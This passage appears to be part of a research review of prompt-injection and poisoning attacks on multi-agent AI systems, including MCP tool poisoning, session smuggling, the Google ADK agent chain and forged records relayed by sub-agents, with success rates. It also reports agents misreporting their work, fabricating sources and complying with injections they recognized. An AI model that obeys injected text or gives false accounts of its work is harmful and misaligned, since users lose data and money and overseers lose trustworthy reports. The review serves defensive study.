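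The average success rate was 36.5% across 20 model settings, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% to 36.7% for attacks that made the model call a different tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the request. A user would probably find it harder to notice too.

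### Why their success rates are not comparable

The two averages, 40.35% and 36.5%, are close by coincidence. MCP Security Bench counted an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal, while MCPTox only required the model to propose the harmful call. MCPTox also excluded invalid replies from its totals, which raises the rate for any model that often produces them. It counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, because the attack was supposed to stay hidden. These cases made up 18.9% of the failures and could still do harm in a real system.

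The results for four models that appear in both benchmarks show how much the averages hide.

| Model | MCPTox average | MSB, instructions in descriptions | MSB, responses impersonating the user | MSB average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.62% | 91.80% | 58.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.46% | 7.54% | 30.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% | 4.92% | 42.95% | 23.37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 4.92% | 35.08% | 19.74% |

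GPT-4o-mini's average attack success rate is about the same on MCPTox and MCP Security Bench, but the averages cover different attacks. MCPTox tests poisoned descriptions. The closest attack in MCP Security Bench hardly ever worked on this model, whose high average there comes from other attacks. The benchmarks also used differently worded descriptions and different attacker goals, so a success rate for "poisoned descriptions" depends heavily on which descriptions the researchers wrote.

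A third benchmark, *When the Manual Lies* (2026), ran 32 cases of poisoned tool descriptions five times each on eight models. Attacks that aimed to execute commands succeeded 96% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet. In MCP Security Bench, attacks that put instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 66.89% of the time on the same model.

These differences matter less for comparisons within one benchmark. In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 followed instructions hidden in tool descriptions 48.85% of the time, but followed tool responses that impersonated the user only 0.33% of the time. The most likely explanation is that its training covered hostile tool responses much better than hostile tool descriptions.

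### Results on 2026 models

The best evidence on newer models comes from Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They tested 18 models in 12 frameworks (software kits for building agents), though one of the 12 was a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. They ran 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them through tool descriptions. The agents ran real tools, and a separate server recorded whether any stolen data arrived.

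Overall, the attacks succeeded in 22.9% of scored runs. In 64.9% of those successes, the only evidence was that the agent had made the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the agent had also contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, the server had received the secret. Counting only confirmed theft would lower the overall success rate to about 3%.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. In MCPTox, every model refused fewer than 3% of attacks. Both older benchmark papers concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That no longer holds as a general rule. Two of the strongest models in the 2026 study were among the hardest to attack, so how developers train a model now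 seems to matter more than how capable it is.

The low rates don't show that the problem is solved, however. Many of the scenarios build on published attacks, which developers may have trained their models to resist, and an attacker could tailor an attack to a particular model. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway. Researchers had previously inferred from models' hidden states that a model can recognize an attack and still comply, and these runs are direct evidence of it.

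The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and none had a defense designed for poisoned tools. Two had lower rates because of features their developers had added for other reasons: Pydantic AI rejects duplicate tool names (16.6%), and AG2 restricts what its agents can execute (4.6%). These results do not necessarily contradict those of Huang and colleagues, who tested finished applications with their own warnings and approval dialogs.

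Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. They sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all five.

### How timing changes the outcome

Most of these experiments put the hostile text in place before the agent starts. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing. WebMCP lets a website offer tools directly to an agent, and the list of tools can change while the page is open. The attacker controlled only a third-party script on the page, such as an advertisement. The experiments tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including an online purchase and a software update. An attack succeeded if the agent called a hostile tool and task data reached the attacker.

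One kind of attack replaced a legitimate tool with a hostile one of the same name. In the timing test, the attack always succeeded when the replacement happened before the agent started work. It never succeeded when the replacement happened after the agent had fetched its list of tools, whether just before its first call or after it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the replacement must come before the first call, but two of the three timings that failed also came before it. The results fit better with a cutoff when the agent fetches its list. Yet in their main experiment, the replacement took effect only after a trigger during the session and still succeeded 94% of the time, so the exact cutoff is unclear.

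The other kind of attack added a hostile tool and described it as a required step in the task. Its success rate fell gradually the later the tool appeared, from 82% before any sensitive data had entered the context to 62% afterward and 28% just before the agent's final action. This may be because an agent near the end of its task has fewer steps left in which to call an extra tool.

The two attacks also affected the user's task differently. Agents with a replaced tool completed the task only 18% of the time, because the hostile tool usually stalled the work at the first step. Many users would notice that. Lee and colleagues attribute the stalling to how they built the hostile tool, so an attacker might be able to avoid it. In the main experiment, the misleading description succeeded less often, at 59%, but agents completed 81% of the tasks, and users who get what they asked for have little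 reason to check what else happened.

Better models may help with only one of these attacks. Misleading descriptions succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59% on the three newer models. The success rate for replaced tools fell only from 100% to 94%. That attack can succeed even when the model's reasoning is sound, because the model chooses the right tool and the hostile version runs under the same name.

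The remedy therefore has to come from the software around the model. When Lee and colleagues tied each tool name to the source that first registered it, replacement attacks stopped working. Limiting the data third-party tools could receive stopped the theft in the other attacks, although agents still called the hostile tools in most attempts. All these tests used a software substitute for Chrome's built-in version of WebMCP, so the results may differ in real browsers.

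### Conditions in which attacks failed

Instructions that hijack an agent from a tool response may fail in a tool description. Wang and colleagues moved instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of hostile tool results, into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for MCPTox. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool response stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and may give the model no reason to act on it. A model that passes a test of one route may therefore still be vulnerable through another.

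Attacks also became less effective when the agent had an honest alternative. In MCP Security Bench, false errors succeeded 39.21% of the time when the agent had only the hostile tool. When an honest version was also available, they succeeded 30.38% of the time if the hostile tool's description praised the tool and 14.62% if its name resembled the honest tool's. Combining methods weakened these attacks because the agent first had to choose the hostile tool, although Zhang and colleagues say that combining methods makes attacks stronger.

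None of the three models in the WebMCP study ever called the unfamiliar hostile tool when its name and description were neutral. Claude Opus 4.6 also completed all 40 runs without calling a tool whose instructions were buried in a description of about 1,200 words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called it 72% of the time.

Results were less consistent for a label that marks a tool as read-only. An attack that relied on this label succeeded 6% of the time across the four tasks, but 87% of the time in a separate test with one task and a different tool name. The label's effect probably depends on what else the model reads about the tool, so neither figure should be treated as the effect of the label alone.

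## Instructions sent by another agent

An orchestrator depends on what other agents tell it. If a sub-agent reports an error, the orchestrator looks for another way to do the work, and if a remote agent asks a question, the orchestrator usually answers. An attacker can exploit this by inserting text into an honest agent's report or by running one of the other agents.

### A false error that passes through a sub-agent

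*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how honest sub-agents can pass on an attack. In its simplest example, a user asks a multi-agent system to show the contents of a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains harmful code and a false error message saying that the file can only be viewed by running it. The file-reading agent reports this message as the result of its attempt. The orchestrator then tells a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

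The orchestrator is still trying to show the user the file, but it is now using false information about how to do that. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents work on, from metadata, the error messages and progress reports that help the system decide which agent acts next. The false error message is data because it is part of the file's content, but the orchestrator treats it as metadata.

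They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with settings close to the defaults. They tried three of AutoGen's several ways to coordinate agents, which made five setups in all. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each model in each setup, they used three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran every version ten times. They altered the code-running agent to record the attempt and stop instead of running the harmful code.

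In the main test, the attack began with a web page that led the system to download the harmful file. It succeeded at these rates:

| Setup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
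| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The results range from 2% to 100%, so an average is a poor guide to any particular system. The averages in the paper also seem to contain an error. Triedman and colleagues give 45% to 64% for the five setups, but their results for individual models imply about 49% to 77%. The main cause seems to be that the AutoGen averages for web pages and local files were swapped.

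The way the hostile text arrived also mattered. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT tried to run the code in 90% of the web runs but only 8% of the runs that started from a local file. In AutoGen, a web page that showed the text only as an image still worked 27% to 36% of the time on average. AutoGen's Round Robin setup, which calls agents in a fixed order without an orchestrator, was no safer than the other two. Its agents could still see part of what the others had done and reported.

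### Why a system can fail when its agents resist

When the researchers directly asked systems using GPT-4o to run harmful code, the systems refused 72% of the time and never ran it. With the same model, the web attack succeeded 58% to 90% of the time. Three older forms of indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time in the four setups where the researchers tried them. The Gemini results are weaker evidence that a resistant agent can still fail, because the systems using Gemini never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time.

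This can happen because the agents divide the work. The file-reading agent only reads and reports, so it has little to refuse. The orchestrator receives the error from its own sub-agent and may not treat it as untrusted. The code-running agent receives its order from the orchestrator, which has the authority to give it. Even if the code-running agent ranked its sources perfectly, the instruction hierarchy would give it no reason to disobey. It could still refuse because the code is harmful.

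Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents "confused deputies", a term Norm Hardy introduced to computer security in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

In some runs, an agent noticed the danger but the system went ahead. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote warnings next to it, but told the orchestrator that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent then ran it. A refusal protects the system only if the orchestrator treats it as a reason to stop, rather than as another obstacle to work around, like the false error.

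In one run, the user asked AutoGen only to describe a harmless file in a folder that also contained several attack files. After describing it, the system explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

Triedman and colleagues present their attack as different from indirect prompt injection, but it fits the usual definition. They are therefore comparing an injection that suits the system with three generic ones. They also did not test the same false error on a single agent, so their results can't separate the effect of the relay from that of the disguise. The disguise probably matters a good deal, because false errors from tools often succeeded in the tests by Zhang and colleagues without a sub-agent relaying them.

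The models date from 2024, so the success rates should not be read as current. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of the poisoned tools that Shaikh and Montaruli tried in 2026. They might resist this attack too, but that study tested hostile tools, not reports from a trusted sub-agent.

### Extra turns from a remote agent

The agents in those experiments were honest. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described "agent session smuggling", a technique that a hostile remote agent could use once another agent had delegated a task to it.

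The attack works because an A2A task can involve a conversation. The user's agent sends an ordinary request. Before answering, the remote agent sends further messages, and the user's agent replies to or acts on them as part of the same task. The remote agent then returns the expected answer.

Both demonstrations used a financial assistant, which served the user, and a hostile research assistant. In one, the user asked for an investment portfolio and profile and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing to the research assistant, which responded with a series of questions that looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant gradually disclosed its earlier conversation with the user, its system instructions, and its tools with their input schemas. In the financial assistant's log, the smuggled exchange takes up the 17 lines between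 the original request on line 10 and the final answer on line 28.

In the other demonstration, the user again asked for news. The research assistant sent extra "processing requirements" before its answer, and the financial assistant used its trading tool to buy 10 shares the user had not requested. The user also got the news summary. This attack assumed the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, either from public information or from an earlier attack like the one described above.

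A developer's interface displayed every step in these tests. In an ordinary chat product, the user would probably have seen only the summary and might have learned of the purchase from their account balance.

The questions are harder to guard against than the purchase. Suppose the travel agent in the Porto example asks the assistant whether the user needs parking, a reasonable question. It then asks for the highest price the user would pay, which could help it narrow the search but also lets it quote just below that price. Then it asks for a passport number, which some hotels need. A rule that the assistant may take facts but not instructions from outside text does not help, because the assistant is giving facts away. It has to judge what each answer is for, using an explanation supplied by the travel agent itself.

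A hostile agent that runs on a language model can also adapt its next message to the reply it gets. Palo Alto Networks argues that this makes the attack harder to detect than attacks through MCP, whose servers generally handle each call separately and do not reason. The difference is one of degree, because an MCP server can have a model behind it and, under the July 2026 version of the protocol, can answer a call by asking for more input. Still, several extra messages look less unusual in A2A, where back-and-forth conversation is normal.

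The attack exploits the trust between agents. Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A itself, and the attack could work over any protocol that retains conversation history. The company considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. It had seen no real attack of this kind. It reported two successful demonstrations but no success rate, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. Its main advice is to have the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model cannot influence. It also recommends its own products as a defense.

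### Text in an Agent Card

A remote agent can influence a host agent before they exchange any messages, because the remote agent's provider writes its Agent Card, which the host agent's model may read. If the model reads every stored card, as in the booking system that Keysight traced, a card could affect the task even if the host agent never contacts the agent it describes.

Palo Alto Networks lists several ways to abuse an agent's card, each similar to an attack that uses poisoned MCP tools. The description can contain instructions for the agent that reads it. The listed skills and examples can lead that agent to send more information than the task needs. A hostile agent can copy the name and skills of a legitimate one. A provider can also change its card, or the agent behind it, once others trust it.

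A card can cause harm without containing an instruction. One agency's card might falsely state that other agencies' prices for Porto leave out a compulsory city tax. The hotel assistant might then choose that agency, or add an imaginary tax to every other quote. Praise in a tool's description has helped hostile tools get chosen, but a model can't treat praise as a sign of an attack, because providers have an ordinary commercial reason to praise their agents.

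The list analyzes possible threats and gives no success rates for cards. Experiments on tool descriptions are the nearest evidence, but their results varied too much with the wording to supply an estimate. A signed card can prevent a stranger from impersonating a known provider, but the provider's own claims may still be false.

### A chain of authority in Google's ADK repository

The most detailed case of one agent triggering another comes from the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, which developers use to build agents. The repository holds the project's code and the discussion around it. Anyone could propose a code change by submitting a pull request, or report a problem by opening an issue. Google ran AI agents there to help the project's maintainers.

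*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the security company Pillar, describes how an outsider's text could reach an agent that was meant to take requests only from trusted people. One agent sorted incoming pull requests and could only read, label and comment on them. A more powerful agent reviewed code and carried out other requests, but it started only when someone with a trusted account posted a comment that called it.

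The sorting agent commented from an ordinary user account named adk-bot, rather than a bot identity with limited rights. The account was a collaborator, and collaborators could call the powerful agent. Anyone who controlled the wording of the sorting agent's comments could therefore call the powerful agent too.

| Stage | What it could do | Why the next stage accepted its output |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's pull request | Add text to a public page | The sorting agent had to read the text to do its job |
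| Sorting agent | Read, label and comment on pull requests | Its comments appeared under the adk-bot account |
| adk-bot account | Call the powerful agent, as a collaborator | The software checked that a trusted account had posted the comment |
| Powerful agent | Change pull requests and issues | No further agent was needed |

The account check worked as designed because adk-bot had posted the comment, but the check could not detect that an outsider had determined what the comment said. The powerful agent then received the comment as its prompt, so it was given a request to carry out that came from text the first agent was only supposed to examine.

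One agent's instructions reached the other through a public comment, without A2A or any other agent protocol connecting them. A security review that looked only for direct connections between agents could have missed this path, since each agent appeared to be dealing with GitHub, the site that hosts the repository.

The powerful agent's settings also restricted its tools less tightly than its designers had apparently intended. An attacker could use the agent to obtain its job's access token, a credential that lets a program act on the repository. With this token, the attacker could not change the code directly but could edit other people's comments, dismiss reviews and post an approving review as GitHub's automation account.

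Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might use these powers to get malicious code into the project. The attacker would submit the code in one pull request and use a second to hijack the agents. They would then edit the first pull request's history to make it look as if a maintainer had requested an automated review and the code had passed. A maintainer would still have to merge the change into the project, but would be relying on a false record.

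### What Pillar tested and how Google responded

Lisichkin tested the handoff between the two agents in a replica of the repository's setup, using accounts that Pillar controlled. The sorting agent ignored the injected request at first, but complied after Lisichkin made it look like part of the project's normal contribution procedure. The sorting agent's comment then started the powerful agent, which listed the tools it could use, including some that its designers had not meant it to have. In a separate demonstration, Lisichkin showed how an attacker could falsify the review history.

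In the live repository, another researcher had already made the sorting agent post a harmless marker, showing that it was open to injection. A genuine review had also shown that the automation account could approve changes. However, Lisichkin did not report running the whole chain against Google's live agents. The chain succeeded in the replica after several attempts, but Lisichkin did not report how often the final version worked.

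Pillar reported the problem on June 2, 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On July 9 Google said it had hardened the repository but would not pay a reward. Google reasoned that the attack could tamper with a pull request, but a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code. Its program does not reward reports of attacks that must deceive a person to compromise the software. Google gave Pillar an honorable mention instead.

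Google's decision concerned the final harm and did not dispute that one agent could trigger the other. The attack is less serious than one that changes the code automatically, because it needs a maintainer's approval. But it targeted the information a maintainer would use to decide, so the approval would have offered less protection than it normally does. Nobody tested whether the project's maintainers would believe the altered record, so it is unknown how much less.

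Google had meanwhile added two automated jobs to the repository. One analyzed issues and pull requests from outsiders and could comment on them as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked it to. An outsider could again get the first agent to call the second. The restrictions on which commands the agents could run were also too weak, so an attacker could run other programs and steal credentials from the machine.

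Pillar reported this on June 5. In this case, an attacker might not have needed the second agent to steal adk-bot's access token and Google Cloud credentials, because both were already available on the machine running the job that read outsiders' text. Lisichkin could not determine from public information whether the token allowed changes to the project's main code.

By July 2 Google had removed both jobs, although adk-bot's token still had broad access. Google later judged the impact smaller than reported, because code went through another internal review before entering Google's codebase. It confirmed that the exposed cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, but in a project used only for managing GitHub. Google said on July 21 that it had fixed the problem. When Pillar published its account on August 3, Google had not yet decided on a reward for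 the second report.

Pillar calls this the first practical, real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. That claim depends on what counts as real-world. The repository, its agents and the trusted account were real, and Pillar observed other people attempting injections there. But Lisichkin demonstrated the step from the sorting agent to the powerful one in a replica, and does not report that any attacker used it. The case is good evidence that a large company had deployed a vulnerable arrangement of agents, rather than a record of an attack on that company.

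### Crossing from one protocol to another

An attack can also pass between the protocols that agents use, which the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls "protocol pivoting". Mohiuddin's draft *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), submitted to an internet standards body in June, describes the attack in four steps. First, injected text reaches an agent that uses MCP. The agent then calls a tool that can reach an internal service. Next, it delegates work through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

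*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, describes an attack in the opposite direction, in which a hostile agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to MCP tools. It argues that the designers of each protocol assumed it would operate alone. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes the related point that existing methods do not examine the security of software that translates between protocols.

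The concern is reasonable because a label such as "untrusted tool result" protects an agent only while the label stays with the text. If the agent summarizes that result and sends the summary through A2A, the receiving agent sees a message from a known partner. But Syed reports no test of the four-step chain and leaves it for further analysis. The draft does include a scanner for flaws in MCP servers, but Mohiuddin had tried it only on test servers built to contain those flaws. The draft was set to expire on December 3, 2026.

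Mohiuddin's later disclosures concern one part of such a chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed a similar flaw in their MCP servers after Mohiuddin contacted them. The servers accepted an address or path from an agent and sent a request to it without properly checking where it led. An attacker who had hijacked the agent could therefore use the server to contact internal systems they could not reach directly.

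JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, while the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin had argued in May that if the problem lay in how people build MCP servers, teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five fixes support this argument, but they can't show how common the mistake is because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine.

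*Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), Google's official record of a flaw in its own software, rates the severity at 8.0 out of 10, credits Mohiuddin with finding the flaw, and lists no known exploitation. According to the record, a malicious prompt could trigger the flaw, which makes it relevant to hijacked agents, but the weakness is in the server, and an attacker doesn't have to deceive a second agent to exploit it.

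Some coverage blurred this difference. The title of Antipov (2026), *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, translates roughly as "AI agents have learned to infect one another with commands through MCP trust relationships." Antipov correctly explains that an agent may check a request from a trusted internal agent less strictly than one from outside, but the server flaws cited in the article are not examples of agents infecting one another. The ADK case comes closer, because an instruction passed from one agent to another through a GitHub comment, and the second agent had tools that the first lacked, some of them supplied through MCP.

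## False reports from an agent that was given part of the task

A sub-agent's report can change an orchestrator's decision without containing any instruction. In the Porto example, a forged notice could convince the travel agent that the Alba has ended free cancellation. The agent would report this honestly, and the assistant would then book the Corvo. The false error message that Triedman and colleagues planted worked similarly, but it also included instructions on how to proceed.

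False claims on the web can reach an agent's finished work. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports with citations. For many common topics, the agents kept returning to the same user-written pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the added text cited in 38% to 51% of the reports on a topic.

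Agents also write false reports when nobody is attacking them, so an orchestrator can't treat a false report as a sign of an attack. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37%) made at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged, 69% overstated success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that failed to obtain a document, wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and then used it as a source.

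### A forged record and a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when an orchestrator relies on a weaker model to read the evidence. They wrote 180 short passages, each with a question and two possible answers. The people and events were fictional, so the models could not know the answers from training. They kept the genuine record in a folder of files and added forged files that supported the wrong answer.

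Most of the forgeries had two deliberate flaws. They were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the catalog line that every genuine record had. A careful reader could therefore still find the right answer. The researchers counted an error only if the system had answered the same question correctly without the forgery.

The researchers used two commercial coding agents. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weaker sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol was the orchestrator and GPT-5.6-Terra was the weaker sub-agent. The researchers also built a simple agent program to try other pairs of models. The orchestrator either searched the files itself or handed the search to a sub-agent and worked from its report.

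The forgeries consisted of a notice correcting the record, a senior archivist's note that others had misread it, several sources repeating the false answer, or all three. The table shows the number of errors, with a dash for tests the researchers did not run.

| System | Forgery | Orchestrator reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them | Equally strong sub-agent reads them | Weaker model works alone |
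|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Correction | 31/180 | 128/180 | – | – |
| Claude Code | Correction without the flaws | 175/180 | 173/180 | – | – |
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 | 22/180 |
| Claude Code | Combination | 1/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 | 136/180 |
| Codex | Correction | 172/180 | 180/180 | – | – |
| Codex | Correction without the flaws | 180/180 | 180/180 | – | – |
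| Codex | Archivist's note | 0/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 | 58/180 |
| Codex | Combination | 99/180 | 122/180 | – | – |
| Codex | Repeated sources | 0/180 | 0/180 | – | – |
| Researchers' program | Combination | 27/180 | 149/180 | – | – |
| Researchers' program | Repeated sources | 0/540 | 553/900 | 11/540 | – |

The combined forgery in Claude Code gives the clearest contrast. Opus 5 made one error in 180 runs when it read the files itself, 75 when Haiku read them, and none when another copy of Opus 5 read them. Delegation alone can't explain the errors, because the other copy of Opus 5 also sent back a report. Delegating a search of files with no forgery also caused no errors in 180 runs of either product.

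The pattern also appeared in small tests on an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Orchestrators made no errors in 59 runs when they read these documents themselves, and 32 errors in 60 runs when a weaker sub-agent read them instead.

### What a summary leaves out

Claude Code records what its sub-agents send back, so Wang and Mannby could compare the reports with the files. When Opus 5 read the combined forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When Haiku read it as a sub-agent, its reports mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus 5 then erred in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left this out (64%), compared with 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%).

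The lost warning seems to matter, but it can't explain all the errors. Opus 5 still made 21 errors after receiving the warning, compared with one when it read the forgery directly. The researchers also did not control which reports included the warning, so the reports without it may have been worse in other ways. For the archivist's note, Haiku's reports included a warning in 55 of 180 runs. The error rate was 7% with the warning and 13% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

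*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of lost information more directly. In its simulated office tasks, a reviewing model correctly found that an action needed an approval nobody had given. A model then wrote a handoff for an executor, which could not see the full policy record. The executor never took the forbidden action when the handoff stated the restriction in full. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the restriction, and the executor took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When handoffs left the approval for someone else to settle, fewer of them weakened or lost the restriction (76.7%), but the executor took the forbidden action more often (60.8%). Some handoffs still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality.

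The researchers then put the full restriction back into a set of weakened handoffs, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. This is good evidence that the content of the handoff caused the errors, although the repair could also change the action that the handoff recommended. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary systems because the researchers wrote the prompts to encourage these distortions and required the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative.

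Repeated summarizing loses more information than summarizing once. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had agents work out the hidden rules of 56 small games. For all six models tested, a single agent that kept its full history over eight attempts learned more than a chain of eight agents that each had one attempt and passed on a 300-character note. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier attempts, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, so most of the loss in those games came from summarizing earlier summaries.

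Neither study involved an attacker, but they show that an attacker may not have to hide a forgery's flaws from the orchestrator, because an honest sub-agent can leave them out of its report. A sub-agent's doubts can also be lost, because the next component usually receives the search query, the results and the answer, but not the uncertainty about which result to trust (*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, 2026).

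### How the report arrives and who can see the source

How a report reaches a model affects whether the model accepts it. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false report, word for word, in two ways. Models accepted it in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time from a peer but accepted it from a sub-agent.

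This differs from role confusion, since a model can recognize a tool result correctly and still trust it too much. The instruction hierarchy ranks tool results last as a source of commands, but these models seem to have given them considerable weight as a source of facts. That is usually sensible, because an agent calls a tool to learn something.

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker tried to persuade a worker of a wrong answer, and the worker then reported to an aggregator, which gave the final answer. They tested five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 runs. It made no errors in 780 runs with an honest worker, and none in 780 runs when it received the original source along with the misled worker's report.

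The 751 errors are weak evidence of how gullible the aggregators were. Each aggregator had a single report about a fictional fact and no source to check it against, so it had no good reason to give a different answer. A real orchestrator may have other reports or relevant knowledge. The runs that included the source are more informative, because the aggregators could compare the report with the source, and they always followed the source.

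A test of 13 models had similar results. In the test, a supposed expert argued for the wrong answer and cited evidence. Haiku 4.5 abandoned a correct answer in 112 of 180 runs when the source was no longer visible, but never when it was. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, made errors when the source was visible, in 90 of 180 runs.

Several simple checks also reduced errors in a real coding agent, though with only 40 runs each. Without a check, delegation led to 15 errors. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to three, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. The orchestrator made no errors when instructed to read the record itself. The difference between three errors and one is too small to show that a general warning works better than requiring a quotation. A warning could also make agents doubt genuine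 records, which these error counts do not measure.

### Whether the weakest agent sets the limit

Wang and Mannby conclude that a multi-agent system is only as safe as its weakest agent, but their results show only that the weaker reader removed much, but not all, of the protection that Opus 5 would have given. With the archivist's note in Claude Code, the system made 20 errors, close to the 22 that Haiku made alone. With the combined forgery, Haiku made 136 errors alone and the system made 75, about midway between Haiku's total and the orchestrator's.

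Of the system's 75 errors, 18 were on questions that Haiku had answered correctly on its own, so the system was not just repeating Haiku's mistakes. Some of this is random variation, since repeated tests of the same fact gave different results 13% of the time.

A strong orchestrator was often unsafe even without a weaker agent. GPT-5.6-Sol made 172 errors in 180 runs when it read the correction itself and 99 when it read the combined forgery. Wang and Mannby highlight that orchestrators made only two errors in 1,080 runs when they read the files, but that total covers four of the five settings in which orchestrators almost never failed. Across the whole table, orchestrators made 686 errors in 2,340 runs. More than half of those errors came from the corrections without flaws, which gave even a careful reader little to notice.

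The researchers designed forgeries that a careful reader would catch and a careless one would miss, and they acknowledge that the effect depends on this. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how often a forgery in ordinary use would exploit the same difference between readers.

The weakest agent is also hard to identify. In another of their experiments, a forged document made Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol abandon a correct answer every time, while Haiku 4.5 did so 26% of the time. When a peer merely asserted the wrong answer, the two stronger models never gave in, while Haiku did so 28% of the time. Across 18 models, those that were better at resisting unsupported claims tended to be worse at resisting forged documents. A developer who ranked models by general ability could therefore choose the wrong one to read the files.

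All of these results concern false facts. The agents resisted explicit instructions to automated readers in every setup where the researchers planted them. The false-record attack also did not work in a code repository. Wang and Mannby suggest that this is because agents could check a claim there with a quick search, but they did not test this explanation.

In Claude Code, with the combined forgery, the orchestrator used tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The researchers suggest that delegation gives it fewer occasions to check. But they had forced it to delegate by taking away its file tools, so it could not have opened the record even if the report looked suspicious. In Codex, they could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate. An orchestrator in normal use may be able to read an important file itself, and these experiments do not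 show how often it would.

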